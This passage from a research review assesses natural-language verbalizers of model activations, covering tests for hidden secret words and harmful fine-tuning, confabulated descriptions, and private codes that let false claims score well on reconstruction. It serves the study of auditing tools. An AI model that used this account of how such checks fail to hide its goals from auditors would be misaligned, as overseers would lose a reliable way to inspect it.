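The puzzle test had a particularly good control, which used neutral phrases that the target model had written both with the whole problem and with a fact missing. The tokens were identical, so only the model's internal state could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

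These failures are ambiguous in the way described above, because the target model may not have worked out the sum by the halfway point of the network, where the activations came from. A probe would help settle this, but the researchers trained one only for the sycophancy task. That probe separated the two kinds of reasoning with an AUC of 0.77, against 0.60 for the oracle, but they tested it on its own training examples, which probably inflated its score.

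Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance results on tasks such as sycophancy largely to the oracles' bias towards "No". That bias lowers accuracy but not the AUC, so it doesn't explain the AUC of 0.60. But that figure came from only ten cases of each kind, too few to rule out a much higher true AUC. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles further on a separate set of narrow tasks about written reasoning, and these oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

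Jakkli and colleagues got better results on a fourth task, which was to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning. They then changed an earlier part of the reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack, and kept the tokens at the reading point the same. The oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the text just before that point.

They also tested the oracles on topics that Chinese models censor. Qwen3 has learned about events such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square but avoids discussing them. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it knows the same facts. On some prompts it revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship. An auditor who saw only the oracle's answers would have counted the out-of-domain test as a success.

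The oracles did show some signal on tasks closer to their training. They could predict neighbouring tokens, choose among several plausible reasons for backtracking, and detect slight changes to the target model's activations before those changes showed in its text. Jakkli and colleagues think their results count substantially against using the released oracles as general safety tools, but that the problems can be fixed. They want every future evaluation to include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

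### Can NLAs name a word that the target model hides?

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a control much like the one in the puzzle test, and their verbalizers passed. They took the four open models for which Anthropic's researchers had released NLAs and fine-tuned three copies of each to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Across the twelve copies, descriptions from the original NLAs, with no further training, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

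The prompts contained none of the three words and were identical for all copies of a base model. At positions in these prompts, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were the same throughout, so this difference can't come from text inversion or from that knowledge and must come from the activations.

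The control matters because some words appear in descriptions even when the model isn't hiding them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar test with twenty secret words per base model in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Most words appeared mainly in descriptions of the copy that was hiding them, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" were common in the descriptions of every copy. Looking only at the copy hiding "book" would therefore have overstated the NLA's ability to detect that word.

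A description can contain the correct secret word and still be wrong about the text. One of Torrielli and colleagues' prompts asked for the secret word as a one-word answer. For the copy hiding "ship", the NLA described educational material with definitions and trivia about ships, none of which was in the prompt. The description still counted as a success because it contained "ship", which was what distinguished this copy from the others.

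A secret word that appears in a fifth of the descriptions is also still hard to find, because an auditor who doesn't know the word has to notice it among many others. Comparing these descriptions with the original model's descriptions of the same prompt helps.

### Can NLAs describe the difference between two activations?

NLAs are trained only on whole activations, so the difference between two activations is a kind of vector that training doesn't include. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether NLAs respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations from one unchanged model. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and had the NLA describe the result.

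With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. For analogies where the third word alone never brought up the answer, the combined vector still did so in 77% to 82% of descriptions. The result therefore isn't explained just by a word like "woman" making the NLA mention "queen", and NLAs can handle at least some vectors that no text produced.

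They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of fine-tuned copies. For the Taboo copies, the best places to find the secret word were tokens before the user's message, such as those that mark the start of a turn. The tokens that open the assistant's reply were the least informative. Since attention only reaches backwards, activations before the user's message are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor could therefore look for traces of fine-tuning without finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour, at least for secrets trained in this way.

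The researchers also compared methods on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give harmful advice. They used the same procedure as Karvonen and colleagues, with a newly trained oracle. Grades range from 1 to 5, and each is the average of five runs.

| Harmful training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | NLA | Questioning the models, without activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
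| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than questioning the models but worse, on average, than the other two methods. Its descriptions may have contained more relevant information than its grades reflect. Nearly all of them opened with remarks about genre and format, a pattern learned in the warm start, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, if at all. The model that read the descriptions took the repeated remarks about format as the main finding, so part of the gap between the NLA and the oracle comes from the style of the descriptions.

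An NLA trained on the original model is more reliable for some fine-tuned versions than for others. For the lightly fine-tuned copies of Qwen and Gemma, reconstruction was about as good as on the original models or slightly better. For the Taboo copies of Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts that asked about the secret and 0.075 on neutral prompts. The original NLA was unusable for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had a very large amount of further training on code.

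Further training can bring activation differences into an NLA's domain. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on differences from six Taboo copies and on analogies, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven copies with other secret words, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The share that named another copy's word stayed mostly below 2%, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list more nouns. The same training raised the share of correct descriptions for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

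The trained Qwen NLA also mentioned hints, secrets and refusals less often, perhaps because the bonus rewarded only the word. Its 35.8% comes from an easier kind of test than the 9.2%, because it had been trained on the same game and kind of vector, though not the same words. We therefore shouldn't expect the same improvement for a hidden goal.

### Can NLAs show how a model solves a mathematics problem?

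Reasoning is harder to check than hidden words, because a hidden-word test has a one-word answer. One test of reasoning gives a model a mathematics problem and makes it answer immediately, so any reasoning must happen in a single pass through the network. The verbalizer then receives the activation at the last token before the answer.

Researchers tried this with the released NLAs on about 900 competition problems. On the 123 easiest, descriptions for Gemma-3-27B contained at least a hint of relevant reasoning before 76% of the correct answers, but resembled a coherent line of thought before only 16%. They contained a hint before 14% of the wrong answers. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were similar.

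This test can't rule out that a verbalizer recovers the problem and the likely answer from the activation and then makes up a method that connects them. This would also explain the gap between right and wrong answers, because it is much easier to make up a method that leads to a correct answer. But the gap could also exist because a model that gets a problem wrong may have guessed, with no reasoning to report. Since both explanations are reasonable, a plausible method in a description isn't good evidence that the model used it.

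Bazzani and Mossing include a more lenient version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They use 4,913 problems and five descriptions of each activation, and count a success if a judge who has the problem and the correct answer finds a plausible method in any of the five. Their version is most useful for comparing NLAs, since all of them benefit from the same leniency.

### Can more training make a verbalizer worse?

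Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four training recipes with three runs of each, and tested them repeatedly over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. Scores rose sharply on every test in the first 100 iterations. After that, the scores diverged, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving.

| What the descriptions had to reveal | Scores after the first 100 iterations |
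|---|---|
| The secret word of a Taboo copy | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept that the researchers had added to the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
| A plausible method for a mathematics problem | Fell |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
| The age of a blog's author | Stayed roughly flat |
| Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer | Stayed roughly flat |

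The author and book tests are meant to detect information that Qwen3-8B represents but can't report well. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text, so the descriptions provided something that prompting Qwen did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the evidence was in the text and Qwen had failed to use it when asked.

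In the hint test, the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They removed the mark from the last question to see whether Qwen's answer changed. The description had to reveal what Qwen would have answered without that mark, which recovering the prompt's text could not directly show.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for the different curves. Where scores stay flat regardless of the training recipe, the activations may not contain more information. Where scores fall, the information may be present but help little in rebuilding the activation, so longer training replaces it with details that increase the reward more. Where scores keep rising, the reward favours the information and the NLA is still learning to report it. None of these has been tested directly. An obvious next step for the flat scores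 would be to train a probe on the same activations.

They also found that an NLA trained on layer 24 named six of the Taboo words more reliably when it received activations from an earlier layer, even though those vectors were unfamiliar to it. The words were presumably easier to find there. So a failure at the layer an NLA was trained on doesn't show that the target model has no trace of the secret.

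### When does a score in one domain help to choose between descriptions in another?

A test on other material helps if there is reason to think that the verbalizer that does better on it would also do better on the disputed material. The results above show that the ranking can easily change. The NLA got a higher grade than the oracle on bad medical advice and a much lower one on risky financial advice, even though the two fine-tuned models had the same base and the procedure was identical. An NLA trained for 500 iterations is better than one trained for 100 at naming secret words, but worse at describing how a model solved a problem.

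To help settle a dispute between verbalizers, a test has to resemble the dispute, especially in the kind of claim being made. Suppose two verbalizers name different secret words for a newly fine-tuned copy of Qwen. Their scores on other secret-keeping copies of Qwen are relevant if both took the same test and beat a control in which they were given the wrong copy's activations, while their scores on web text are much less relevant. If the dispute is about whether the model intends to deceive its user, good scores on secret words are weak evidence, because intentions may be harder to read than words and the verbalizer may never have had to report one correctly. An in-domain score is more useful for ruling out a verbalizer than for confirming that its description is correct.

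Even a relevant score may leave a dispute open. Say that on comparable questions verbalizer A is right with probability $a$ and verbalizer B with probability $b$, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. If they contradict each other, the probability that A is right is

$$P(\text{A is right} \mid \text{A and B disagree}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{1-ab}.$$

If verbalizer A were right 35% of the time and B 15%, and their errors were independent, then when they disagreed A would be right 31% of the time, B 10%, and neither about 58%. Verbalizers built from the same base model probably share some errors, so the real figures would differ. But at the success rates common in out-of-domain tests, the better verbalizer's description can easily be more likely to be right than the other's and still probably be wrong.

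## Does rebuilding the activation show that a description is correct?

A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but the description can still contain false claims. Reconstruction is still worth examining because it can score any description of any activation without a known correct answer.

### What reconstruction has in its favour

In-domain and out-of-domain tests work only on activations whose contents somebody already knows, but computing a reconstruction score requires only the description, a reconstructor and the original activation. A verbalizer that wrote the same plausible paragraph about every activation would have an FVE of at most 0, because the reconstructor receives only the text.

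Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether better reconstruction comes with more informative descriptions. They built five evaluations where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. For NLAs trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scores improved as FVE rose during training, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus NLA's score on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

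This supports a fairly modest claim. The researchers point out that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other. The relationship between FVE and the scores also doesn't hold across target models. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. The relationship can fail even within one training run, as in Bazzani and Mossing's runs on Qwen3-8B, where some scores fell while the reconstruction reward kept improving.

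### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. To rebuild an activation, a text has to *identify* it (pick it out from other activations), but doesn't have to *characterize* it (state correctly what it does in the model).

Their example is a description with two clauses: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation, in which case deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false clause, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

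One reply is that characterizing words do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter Claude's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the reconstruction score depends on where a word moves the vector, not on whether the word is true. In the rhyme case, the evidence came from the change in Claude's behaviour rather than from the score.

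The argument shows that a false description can score as well as a true one, but not how often this happens. If false claims usually pushed the rebuilt activation away from the original, the score would be an imperfect but useful guide to truth. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof and that the team supports its case studies with other methods.

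### How much does one false claim change the score?

Denamganaï measured this on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The NLA described one activation near the end of each conversation. Its own reconstructor then rebuilt an activation from each of several candidate descriptions, and Denamganaï ranked the descriptions by the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original. This setup favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and because the ranking uses the original activation, which a human reader doesn't have.

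Denamganaï first compared the right description of each conversation with eight of the NLA's descriptions of other conversations. The right description did better in all 320 comparisons. For a harder test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote each description to make one claim false, leaving at least 96% of the words unchanged. Denamganaï dropped about half of the rewrites because a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged, which left 35 conversations.

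The original beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points, 95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%). Guessing would give 50%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than guessing. Results were similar for rivals with two or four false claims, between 56% and 65%, but those rivals also differed from the original by only a word or two.

The rewriting hadn't garbled the text. When the reconstructor had to match a description to one of 40 activations, it chose correctly for 94.9% of the rivals and 95.0% of the originals. There was also a hint that the reconstructor responds to meaning. Denamganaï tried six ways of swapping a word without making any particular claim false, and the original beat those versions between 48% and 51% of the time.

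The small effect of a false claim has a geometric explanation. The NLA's reconstructions already miss the original activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the description moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. Let $t$ be the original error and $d$ the size of a movement at exactly right angles to it. The original activation, the old reconstruction and the new one then form a right-angled triangle on a sphere, and the new error $t'$ follows from

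$$\cos t' = \cos t \cos d.$$

If $t$ is 30 degrees and $d$ is 3 degrees, then $\cos t' = 0.8660 \times 0.9986 = 0.8648$, so $t'$ is about 30.14 degrees. The reconstruction has moved by 3 degrees, but its error has grown by only 0.14 degrees. For small movements, the error grows by roughly $d^2/(2\tan t)$ in radians, so halving the movement cuts that increase to a quarter. With Denamganaï's averages of 22 degrees for $t$ and 1.6 degrees for $d$, the formula gives about 0.055 degrees, close to the measured values for one-word changes.

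Near-right angles are expected because this model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A false claim would have to move the reconstruction along the direction of the existing error to affect the score much.

| Change to the description | Average growth of the reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05 degrees |
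| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of another conversation instead | 23.86 degrees |

A harmless rewording therefore worsens the score about thirty times as much as a false claim does. If the scores of two descriptions differ by a degree or two, the wording alone could explain the difference.

Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true, which looks doubtful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues used a judge model to check descriptions from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge rated 92.6% of the claims as either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. If a claim was already false, Denamganaï's rewrite only replaced one false claim with another, and no method could do better than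 chance on such a pair. The reconstructor may therefore be better at recognizing true claims than 60.2% suggests. Denamganaï's experiment also comes from a single-author draft and covers only one trained NLA.

### Does the reconstructor prefer true claims?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions that the Opus 4.6 NLA produced on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims were true of that text. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

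This is the best evidence that reconstruction is related to whether a description is true, and it fits Denamganaï's slight preference for the original. But Šekrst and Geld take the result for related false claims as a sign that the score measures closeness to the topic. True claims would then score better on average because they tend to be closest to the topic. Their reading fits the results well. If it is right, the score helps least when two descriptions agree on the topic but contradict each other on a detail, which is when readers most need help.

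Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested how much of a description affects the reconstruction score. For each of 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions of web text, a model changed only that claim, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited description. A reconstruction scored 1 if it was perfect and 0 if it was no closer to the original than to an unrelated activation. The unedited descriptions averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of the edits lowered the score by more than 0.05, while 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6% by more than 0.10.

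Dingeto notes that about 2% is a lower bound. In one control, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The geometry above is another reason to expect low numbers, because an edit can move the reconstruction noticeably and barely change the score. The result therefore means that the verbalizer would have lost almost no reward by writing something else, not that 98% of the claims are false or that the reconstructor ignores them.

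The general subject seems to account for most of the score. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of it, while masking their content words left only 4%. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation. Probes recovered specific facts with only about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the gist. If the activation doesn't contain a detail, describing that detail correctly can't improve the verbalizer's reconstruction score.

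### Can false claims help the reconstruction?

Incorrect descriptions can still be enough to rebuild the activation if the verbalizer and the reconstructor have come to use them as a code. Dingeto showed this with small language models trained on template-based stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

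In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA described her as being at a market with a mirror and then painting. The reconstruction from this description still scored 0.94, and changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score. The activation couldn't have contained Mia's activity, which came later in the story, so "paint" must have conveyed something else to the reconstructor. Private codes like this, in which words carry something other than their ordinary meaning, appeared in all five runs with standard training.

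Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had not trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. For the parts of the story with codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still mattered to the new reconstructions, so the drop wasn't just the result of a worse reconstructor.

Tests on real NLAs have found little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had predicted a large effect but found that a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way. But one paraphrase in twenty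 moved it more than 25% of the way, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the exact wording. They are much weaker evidence against a code carried by a false claim, as in Mia's story, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim, and a paraphrase of "at the market" still puts her at a market. Another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewrites made the descriptions more coherent, partly by removing claims that contradicted each other, and it lowered FVE substantially. They attribute the drop to lost information, which is reasonable, but some of that information may have come from false claims, since two contradictory claims can't both be true.

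Replacing the reconstructor is the more direct test. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which the reconstructor from one model's NLA could use descriptions from another's. The switch lost the equivalent of about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of what these descriptions convey therefore doesn't depend on a code between two particular models. The loss could come from private codes or from differences between the target models.

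### Changing the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that matter to the reconstruction. The verbalizer learned to restructure its sentences so that it scored better, but the share of claims that mattered did not rise. Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model instead, with a method called RECAP. Small linear classifiers read the target model's activations during its training and predict chosen content, such as whether certain words occurred in the text. Their error becomes part of the target model's own loss:

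$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the chosen content counts. The classifiers' labels come from outside the model, so a verbalizer cannot pass the classifiers by writing in a code that only the reconstructor can decode.

In the story models, new NLAs then described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. The target model's loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token, which means that it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

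Dingeto then tried Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. Keeping 64 words readable raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, while keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. With 64 words, 44% of the context words that a new verbalizer named were correct, compared with 6% for an ordinary Pythia. Many of the new verbalizer's claims were still false, and a probe was more reliable.

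In another of Dingeto's tests on these Pythia models, an adversary replaced a true word in the description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This reduced the reconstruction penalty by about 87% compared with a random false word. A probe on the RECAP model's activations still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model's activations did no better than chance. NLA training also selects descriptions for their reconstruction score, so the false claims that remain after training may well be ones that the score hardly penalizes.

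RECAP can't settle a dispute about an existing model, since it changes the model under study. It covers only content that somebody chose in advance, so it is poorly suited to finding unexpected goals. The classifiers also need to be applied during later training. When Dingeto continued training without them, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps, though applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

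### Do descriptions become more accurate as FVE rises?

Lek and colleagues show that even a perfect reconstructor would leave some true information unrewarded. A verbalizer may write the same description $z$ for many activations. If the reconstructor answers with a vector $u$ of length 1, its average squared distance from those activations is $2 - 2\,u \cdot \mu(z)$, where $\mu(z)$ is their mean. The best choice of $u$ points in the direction of the mean, which gives

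$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|.$$

The best possible score therefore depends only on the mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. Correctly describing it as horizontal rules out two of the four directions, but the mean of left and right is zero, the same as the mean of all four. The lowest possible loss is 2 with or without the description, so writing it doesn't improve the verbalizer's best possible score.

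Real activations are unlikely to be so symmetrical. The result is also about true information that goes unrewarded, not false claims that earn a reward. To find out what happens in practice, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open multilingual model. During training, the descriptions became more informative and better distinguished texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". But the share of claims that the source text didn't support also grew, reaching 78% to 84% by the end.

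Lek and colleagues combined this share with the number of writing defects into one index, whose correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Still, it conflicts with the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

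- Lek and colleagues count a claim against the NLA if the source text neither supports nor contradicts it, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured verifiably false claims. As descriptions become more specific, they may add details that the text doesn't settle.
- Half of the index consists of writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse, so the two studies agree on that part.
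- The new NLAs are for open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the flat rate comes from Claude models.
- Lek and colleagues cut descriptions off after 150 tokens, while a full NLA description has around 500. If training moves the details towards the beginning, this would raise the measured rate.
- The judges also differ: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the newer study, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' detailed analysis of false claims.

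The counting rule seems the most likely cause, which would be easy to check by separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones at each stage of training. Either way, neither study found that descriptions became more accurate as FVE rose.

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, *Flow-NLA*, whose different reward may help. The reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. The verbalizer gets a higher reward if its description makes this easier, at noise levels from very low to very high. In the example above, calling the activation horizontal would now be rewarded, because it helps narrow down the directions that the noisy copy leaves open.

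| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classifying the source text, but most of their claims still lacked support. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. The argument about equal means doesn't explain why unsupported claims became less common.

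### What does a higher score mean when two descriptions compete?

Suppose two NLAs for the same layer of the same model disagree about an activation, and one has an FVE of 0.75 and the other 0.65. The first NLA's descriptions give its own reconstructor more information on average. That is a reason to expect more from it in general, but little reason to believe its description of this activation. Denamganaï summarizes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from deliberately implausible summaries and another from ordinary ones. Their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70 respectively, but a judge model found 0.7% of the claims plausible for the former and 7.6% for the latter.

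Giving both descriptions of the disputed activation to the same reconstructor is more informative. That reconstructor shouldn't have been trained with either verbalizer, because a reconstructor and verbalizer trained together might share a code. The descriptions should also be similar in style. When Dingeto gave the released reconstructor the source text itself, the text scored only 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's description. Dingeto thinks unfamiliar style explains some, but not most, of this gap. Even an entirely true short answer from an Activation Oracle could therefore score lower than an NLA's description.

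If one description still does far worse, by about the 24 degrees that separated descriptions of different conversations, it probably has the wrong subject. A gap of a degree or two is no reason to prefer either description, since paraphrasing alone can produce a gap that small. Even under Denamganaï's favourable conditions, with nearly identical wording and exactly one description assumed to be right, the higher-scoring description would be right about 60% of the time. If there were also a one-in-three chance that both were wrong, that figure would fall to 40%. These figures apply only to claims about the input text. Nobody has measured how often the better-scoring description is right about what a model plans or believes.

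## Why do wrong descriptions sound right?

Wrong descriptions sound right because a verbalizer writes fluent text whether or not it has extracted anything from the activation, and the details it gets wrong usually fit the topic.

How much a convincing description should change a reader's mind depends on how often wrong descriptions are convincing too. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{convincing})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

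As a made-up example, suppose half of all descriptions are correct and 90% of the correct ones sound convincing. If 10% of the wrong ones also sound convincing, a convincing description has a 90% chance of being correct. If 80% of the wrong ones do, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any description.

Better-written descriptions can also be less informative. The Claude NLAs' writing got worse as their descriptions became more informative, so a reader who preferred the better-written text would have chosen the earlier, less informative versions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the logarithm from the reward in informal experiments, the descriptions became much more coherent at the same FVE, although training was slower and some test scores fell slightly.

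### Why does a verbalizer guess?

If an activation doesn't help answer a question, supervised training still rewards the verbalizer for guessing a common answer. For example, if it is asked for a patient's name, it will produce a common name.

Many scoring rules also favour guessing. The judge that Zhao and colleagues used for their main test gives 0 to a wrong name and 0 to a refusal, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead cost $c$ points and a right one earned 1, guessing would pay only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfied

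$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of one point, a verbalizer should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A verbalizer's answer can also sound right because it is vague enough to fit almost any text, which helps it avoid obvious errors. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles' answers were often too vague to falsify, and that the oracles "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific". An auditor who asks for more detail may therefore get an invented answer.

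Bauer and colleagues tried to train these habits out of their oracles by having a judge model reward answers that were specific, falsifiable and not clearly wrong. Some test scores improved and others got worse. They had little time and are unsure they chose the best settings, but they say the main obstacle was the judge, which couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric. They recommend that people read the oracle's outputs themselves, though a person who doesn't know the right answer may have the same difficulty.

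### What does the warm start teach an NLA to write?

An NLA learns what a description should look like from the summaries in its warm start, even though nobody asks it a question. Claude's instructions for writing those summaries encourage it to quote the text, identify the genre and say what the next words must accomplish. Each summary's last point has to describe the very end of the snippet. The description of the rabbit rhyme follows this pattern closely, with remarks on the genre of children's verse, several supposed quotations and a closing paragraph about the final token.

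Claude could quote accurately because it had the snippet. The verbalizer has to produce the same summary from one activation, which may not contain the exact words. Training still rewards it for putting something between the quotation marks, which may be how the NLA came to quote the line about a white jacket. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it less likely that this stage directly encourages them. The flat rate is consistent with false claims originating in the warm start but doesn't prove that they do.

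Claude was also instructed to imagine what a model must be "thinking about." In its summary of the Korean history snippet, it wrote that the move to "the following day" required the political events to continue in sequence. This is a reasonable analysis of the text, but the instruction frames it as an account of a model's processing. A verbalizer trained on such summaries can learn to phrase its own inferences about a text in the same way.

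Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the bias by using mainly ordinary text and few chat transcripts in the warm start. They reasoned that ordinary text has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might guess, but they didn't study the effect carefully. Zhang and Turner's experiment with deliberately implausible summaries suggests that the warm start matters a lot.

### How does a question help an oracle invent an answer?

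A question indicates what form an oracle's answer should take. In the electronic-locks case, the oracle's reason about a memorable brand name was irrelevant, but it had the parts an explanation needs: people who made a choice and a purpose for making it.

The clinical test by Zhao and colleagues shows the same effect with facts. They asked verbalizers what medication, associated symptom or history finding a patient's summary mentioned besides the main complaint. They print three cases with the answers of three question-answering verbalizers. All nine answers name a medicine, but none of the three patients' summaries mentions one.

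| What the summary describes | Medicines in the three answers |
|---|---|
| A 44-year-old woman with irregular periods and hot flashes | Premarin (a hormone treatment), birth control pills, hormone replacement therapy |
| A 67-year-old woman who has slept badly since her son's death | Two antidepressants, and the blood thinner warfarin |
| A 17-year-old with chest pain and no flu vaccine this year | Warfarin in all three |

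Most of these medicines suit the patient's complaint, so a reader without the summary would have little reason to doubt them. The question names medication first, which probably contributed. AVPO's question-answering model got the same question but had only a reconstructed text, and it named no medicine in these cases. The cases aren't a random sample, because Zhao and colleagues chose ones in which AVPO did at least as well as the others on the main complaint. But across all 187 summaries with a further finding, the three verbalizers scored only 0.01 to 0.04 out of 1 on this question.

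AVPO's inverter also shows how a verbalizer can avoid inventing something without being trained to refuse. It gave a false name in only 6% of cases even before the preference training, which penalizes unmatched names. The inverter isn't asked for a name, so it can leave the name out. The rates of 87% to 99% for the other verbalizers overstate how many convincing names they invented, because Zhao and colleagues also counted initials and placeholders such as "NAME_1", which few readers would take for a real name.

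If Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had asked an oracle whether Claude represented an English-speaking user as Russian, the oracle could have produced a plausible answer from the question alone. The NLA had no such cue, and the researchers doubt they would have thought to ask that question.

An NLA tends to repeat certain words across descriptions, even when they are wrong. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for copies of Qwen2.5-7B that were hiding some other word. An unprompted mention is therefore good evidence only if the NLA rarely writes the same thing about other activations.

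### Which claims are usually false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the false claims of the Opus 4.6 NLA. They ran it on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim about the input. Haiku then judged whether the text supported each claim, how specific the claim was and, if it was false, whether it was related to the text. The researchers consider Haiku generally reliable but found that it sometimes miscategorized claims.

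One of the texts was about Korean historical records. The claims fall into three levels of detail:

- a theme, such as that the content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty;
- a named person or thing, such as a Korean historical figure called Jungjong;
- a specific detail, such as an alleged quotation.

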